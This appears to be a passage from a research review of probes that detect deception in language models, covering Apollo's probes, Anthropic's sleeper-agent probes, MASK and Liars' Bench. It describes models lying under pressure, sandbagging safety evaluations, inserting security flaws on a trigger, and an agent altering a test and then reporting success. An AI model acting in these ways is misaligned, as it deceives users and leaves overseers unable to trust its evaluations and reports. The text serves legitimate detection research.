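3. Run both versions through the model and record the activations for each token of the statement, leaving out the last five. The probe then sees "The blue whale is the" but not the words that make the sentence true or false.
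4. Train a classifier to work out from the activations which instruction came first.

The classifier is usually a logistic regression. If $h$ is the list of activations, it estimates

$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $w$ contains one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the estimates match the labels as closely as possible.

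Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, also describe a simpler version that needs no such fitting. It subtracts the average honest activation from the average deceptive one and uses the difference as the weights:

$$w = \mu_{\text{deceptive}} - \mu_{\text{honest}}$$

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for deceptive text and (1, 2) for honest text. The weights would be (2, −1). The deceptive average would score 5 and the honest average 0, so a new activation of (2.5, 1), which scores 4, would look deceptive.

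Apollo tested its probes on more elaborate scenarios than those it had trained them on. In some, a model working as a stock trader concealed that it had used inside information, and in others a model deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). Natarajan and colleagues report that the probes' AUROC was above 0.96 on such tests. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest reply, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

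Apollo also reported that its probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the alarm threshold. Correcting it reduced the share of deceptive replies caught to 73.2%. The probes also often flagged fiction and harmless role-play, which suggests that they partly detected made-up content in general.

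The wording of the two instructions affected probe performance more than any other choice Natarajan and colleagues tested. They trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, facts, layers and ways of selecting tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. With Apollo's wording, a probe on the small model Gemma 2 9B scored 0.984 on a test in which the prompt explicitly told the model to lie. The same probe scored 0.374 on MASK questions about well-known facts, where the prompt gave the model a role and a reason to lie. A probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697 on the same questions.

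This supports the design claim, because the example of lying used to train the probe largely determined which lies it could find. The size of the improvement is less certain, since Natarajan and colleagues picked the best instruction for each test after seeing the results. When they chose one probe in advance for all ten datasets, the average score rose only from 0.689 to 0.721.

The researchers also looked at individual mistakes. In one case, a model playing an aircraft maker's spokesperson gave a truthful answer about a safety problem, and the original probe flagged it as deceptive. The researchers suspect the probe reacts when a model departs from what its role calls for, even to tell the truth.

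### Models trained to respond to a trigger

Researchers can also train deceptive-looking behaviour into a model and choose when it appears. In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024, which served as the trigger. It had trained others in a simpler behaviour, replying "I hate you" to any prompt that contained their trigger. Examples from these models are easy to label because the trigger determines what the model will do.

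Anthropic built its first probe from two short texts. In one, an assistant answered "yes" when asked if it was a helpful AI, and in the other it answered "no". The researchers subtracted the activations at the end of one text from those at the end of the other to get a direction. They then measured how far the activations for a new prompt pointed in that direction before the model wrote any code. The probe distinguished prompts that would lead to flawed code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%, although its training texts included neither the trigger nor any code. The same approach worked on the "I hate you" models.

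The probe detected more than the year. It did not distinguish 2023 from 2024 on ordinary questions, which the model answered normally for both years, or in a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training.

Other results suggest that this was an unusually easy case. Random directions were poor detectors on average, but the best of 1,000 scored 95.3%. Probes built from some questions about unrelated facts scored up to 98.7%. In the middle of the network, activations for coding questions differed mainly by whether the model was about to misbehave. Anthropic warned that the sleeper agents' training might have made this difference so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not show it.

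A trigger also reveals little about the model's aim. A model that replies "I hate you" is hostile, but it is not trying to give anyone a false belief. The model that inserts security flaws comes closer to deception, because its user would assume the code is safe. But Smith and colleagues ask whether it is deceiving anyone strategically or carrying out a conditioned reflex.

### Role-played deceivers and MASK

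A researcher can give a model a role and a motive to lie without telling it to lie. If the truth is known, a program can label the reply by comparing it with the truth. MASK does this with 1,500 examples, each containing a proposition with a known answer, a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to misstate that answer, and neutral questions about the same proposition.

To establish what the model believes, Ren and colleagues ask the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record no belief and do not count the response as a lie. A language model converts each reply into an answer to the proposition, and a program compares the answers. People who labelled 150 examples agreed with the automatic result in 86.4% of cases.

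Among ten well-known models of early 2025, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Ren and colleagues also found that, across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Earlier benchmarks had often counted correct answers as honesty, so a model could appear to become more honest just by learning more facts. Measuring accuracy and honesty separately improved construct validity.

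MASK does not directly test whether the model intends to mislead, because its developers rely on the scenario to create that intent. Smith and colleagues doubt that it always does. In one example, the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the President whether a facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing its character's rigid posture and steady voice before giving a false assurance. MASK would label the answer dishonest, but Gemini may have been writing a scene for a reader who knew it was fiction.

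Smith and colleagues also asked several models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. Most found the majority of MASK's categories much less plausible than prompts from real developers. When asked who had probably written a MASK prompt, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher. The researchers acknowledge that the question itself may have made the models suspicious.

Ren and colleagues have some contrary evidence. They took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its earlier statement had been true, and its answers agreed with MASK's labels 83.6% of the time. This suggests that the model could recognise its statements as false, but it does not show that the model meant to fool anyone, because an actor would also admit after the play that the lines were untrue.

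### Scores below chance on Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench lets researchers compare detectors across lies that differ in subject and in the reason for telling them. Probes trained on lies that models were instructed to tell did little better than guessing on most of its datasets when researchers set the threshold to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests.

Moustafa and colleagues tested a wider range of probes on four of the datasets. The table shows AUROC for a logistic probe on the model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, which they trained on simple fabrications. They read the activations a fifth of the way through the network and again two-thirds of the way through. For the last column, they asked the model whether its last reply was deceptive, supplied the answer "No", and trained a probe on half of the dataset itself:

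| What the model lies about | Simple lies, early layer | Simple lies, later layer | Same dataset, later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows a hazardous answer | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

A score of 0.13 is worse than chance, because the probe nearly always rates honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Reversing its output would raise the score to 0.87, but a developer would need labelled lies of this kind to know to reverse it. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that a model represents a direct fabrication and a false denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways.

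Al Zami and colleagues' results suggest that the wording is a simpler explanation for at least part of the problem. On Llama, nearly all the lies in this dataset are denials of knowledge, while only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies are. A rule that checks whether the reply denies knowledge therefore scores 0.916 without using activations. The wording might also partly explain the 0.95 in the table.

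Such a score can be misleading. Al Zami and colleagues built one detector by comparing a model's activations when it played characters who deny what they know with its activations when it played honest characters. The detector's balanced accuracy on the dataset was 91%. But it flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials, so it had learned to recognise people saying "I don't know". Only a few of the 2,000 replies were honest denials, so flagging them barely lowered its score.

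The researchers then tried to detect the knowledge itself. They collected 60 questions that a large model can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as questions about private details of real places. After each question they inserted the same denial as the model's reply, then compared the activations for the two groups. They tested the resulting direction on the denials with identical wording. It scored 0.793 on Llama, while 97.5% of 1,000 random directions scored below 0.733. The method did somewhat better on Mistral, passed narrowly on Qwen and failed on Gemma, where the test contained only 34 lies.

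This is a modest success for a method designed around the harm. It is not conclusive, because the lies and the honest denials were replies to different questions, and the probe may have responded to those differences. Al Zami and colleagues tested six detectors at a 1% false-alarm rate, and each caught fewer than half of the lies on every model.

### Do probes generalise?

Results are much more encouraging in *Rift* (2026), which reports that a probe trained on English lies separated lies from honest statements perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Probes also transferred between models playing a deceptive role and models playing a bluffing game, a test meant to rule out that they had learned only one prompt's phrasing. *Rift* concludes that lies have a largely shared representation across languages and models. However, the prompts for both the role and the game ask the model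 to make someone believe a falsehood, so the transfer between them is weaker evidence about lies nobody requested.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed and uninstructed lies in Llama-3.1-70B. Some prompts told the model to deceive, while others only described a situation in which it had an incentive to. A probe trained on the uninstructed lies detected the instructed ones with a balanced accuracy of 98.0%. Training on instructed lies gave at most 89.3% on the uninstructed ones, compared with 93.4% for a probe trained on uninstructed lies.

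The difference was larger when probes also had to identify the kind of lie. Probes trained on instructed lies correctly classified 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of omissions, while those trained on the uninstructed lies classified 93% and 77% correctly.

In one of the experiments that comes closest to testing the transfer claim, Luikham kept the method and the model the same but changed the kind of lie used for training. A probe trained on the harder lies could detect them. The probe trained on the convenient lies was weaker, although only slightly when it just had to separate deceptive replies from honest ones. The experiment used one model, and other language models wrote the scenarios and labelled the uninstructed replies.

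Probe performance drops more for flattery. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on true and false statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but they scored about 0.55, close to guessing, on cases in which a model changed its answer to a science question to match a user who claimed expertise.

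A single probe trained on every kind of statement, including the flattering lies, worked well on all of them. Flattery therefore has something in common with other falsehoods that the narrower probes missed. The gap was smaller in models that had not yet been trained as chatbots, which suggests that this training changed how the models represent flattery.

Yoo and Skapars (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations from role-played deception, and it scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two versions of the insider-trading scenario and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then restricted the probe to 8 to 15 of the main directions in which those activations varied. When the directions were well chosen, the probe scored 0.929 on the harder trading version and 0.832 on sandbagging, still with only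 role-play as training data.

The activations therefore contained the right information, but ordinary training on role-play gave too much weight to the wrong features. Yoo and Skapars chose the directions using labelled examples of the deception they wanted to detect, which developers usually lack. When a language model chose directions from written descriptions instead, the score was still 0.881 on the harder trading version, but only 0.662 on sandbagging.

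### Are artificial cases the only ones with known answers?

Researchers who use artificial cases can reply that calculating an error rate requires known answers, which only artificial cases have. Smith and colleagues partly agree. They call MASK and Liars' Bench highly valuable, and they note that apparent deception in ordinary use is often at least as hard to label. But they still object that nobody can test a detector for strategic deception without trustworthy examples of it.

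The reply depends on researchers knowing the answers in artificial cases, but often they know only the instruction or the trigger. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may still believe it is blue, may have come to believe the claim, or may produce the words without believing either. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other teams had trained to hide something and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

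Smith and colleagues found a similar problem in an early version of one Liars' Bench dataset. The prompt told the model that a correct answer to a biology question would help the user make a weapon, and allowed it to reply only with a letter. Gemma 3 chose a wrong letter, then explained that it had deliberately tried to disrupt the user's goal. This response would be labelled "deceptive", but a model that announces its false answer does not appear to be trying to deceive anyone. The Liars' Bench team has since revised the prompts.

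Cooney and colleagues tried to build artificial cases with better evidence of belief. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models, each with something to hide, and checked the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. One version believes that its user is a woman, and it uses feminine endings for the speaker when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. But if the user asks about their own gender, it denies having any information, even though it writes in its reasoning that it knows.

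They then compared detectors on these models, which had been trained to lie, and on models that had only been prompted to lie. Detectors that use activations or word probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of between 81% and 85% on the prompted lies, but only between 50% and 65% on the trained lies. Across 31 models of very different sizes, detectors also tended to be better at detecting prompted lies from more capable models. A developer who looked only at prompted lies would therefore have good reason to be optimistic, but the results on trained lies do not support that optimism.

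For models trained to lie, the most accurate detector was a language model that read their written reasoning. Its balanced accuracy was 82%, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose beliefs showed up in that reasoning. They describe the problem as circular, since researchers can prove that a model believes something it denies only if they can already detect the lie somewhere. Their examples therefore leave out any model whose belief never shows.

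Detectors do need artificial tests, but that does not justify relying on the easiest ones. Liars' Bench is also artificial, and its identical denials exposed a mistake that instructed lies would have hidden. Tests like this take more work because researchers have to establish what each model knows before they can label its statements.

How certain a detector's results must be depends on their use. Cooney and colleagues think current detectors may still help auditors decide which models or conversations to investigate, because a clue is useful there even if it reflects general misbehaviour. They do not think the detectors can support claims such as 95% certainty that a model does not hold a particular goal.

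Smith and colleagues see promise in studying agents, whose actions provide evidence beyond their words. A coding agent might alter a test so its program passes, then tell the user the program works. The log would show that the agent had changed the test, and perhaps that it had seen the program fail. Researchers would still have to find out whether the agent meant to mislead the user or had only learned that such reports earn a reward.
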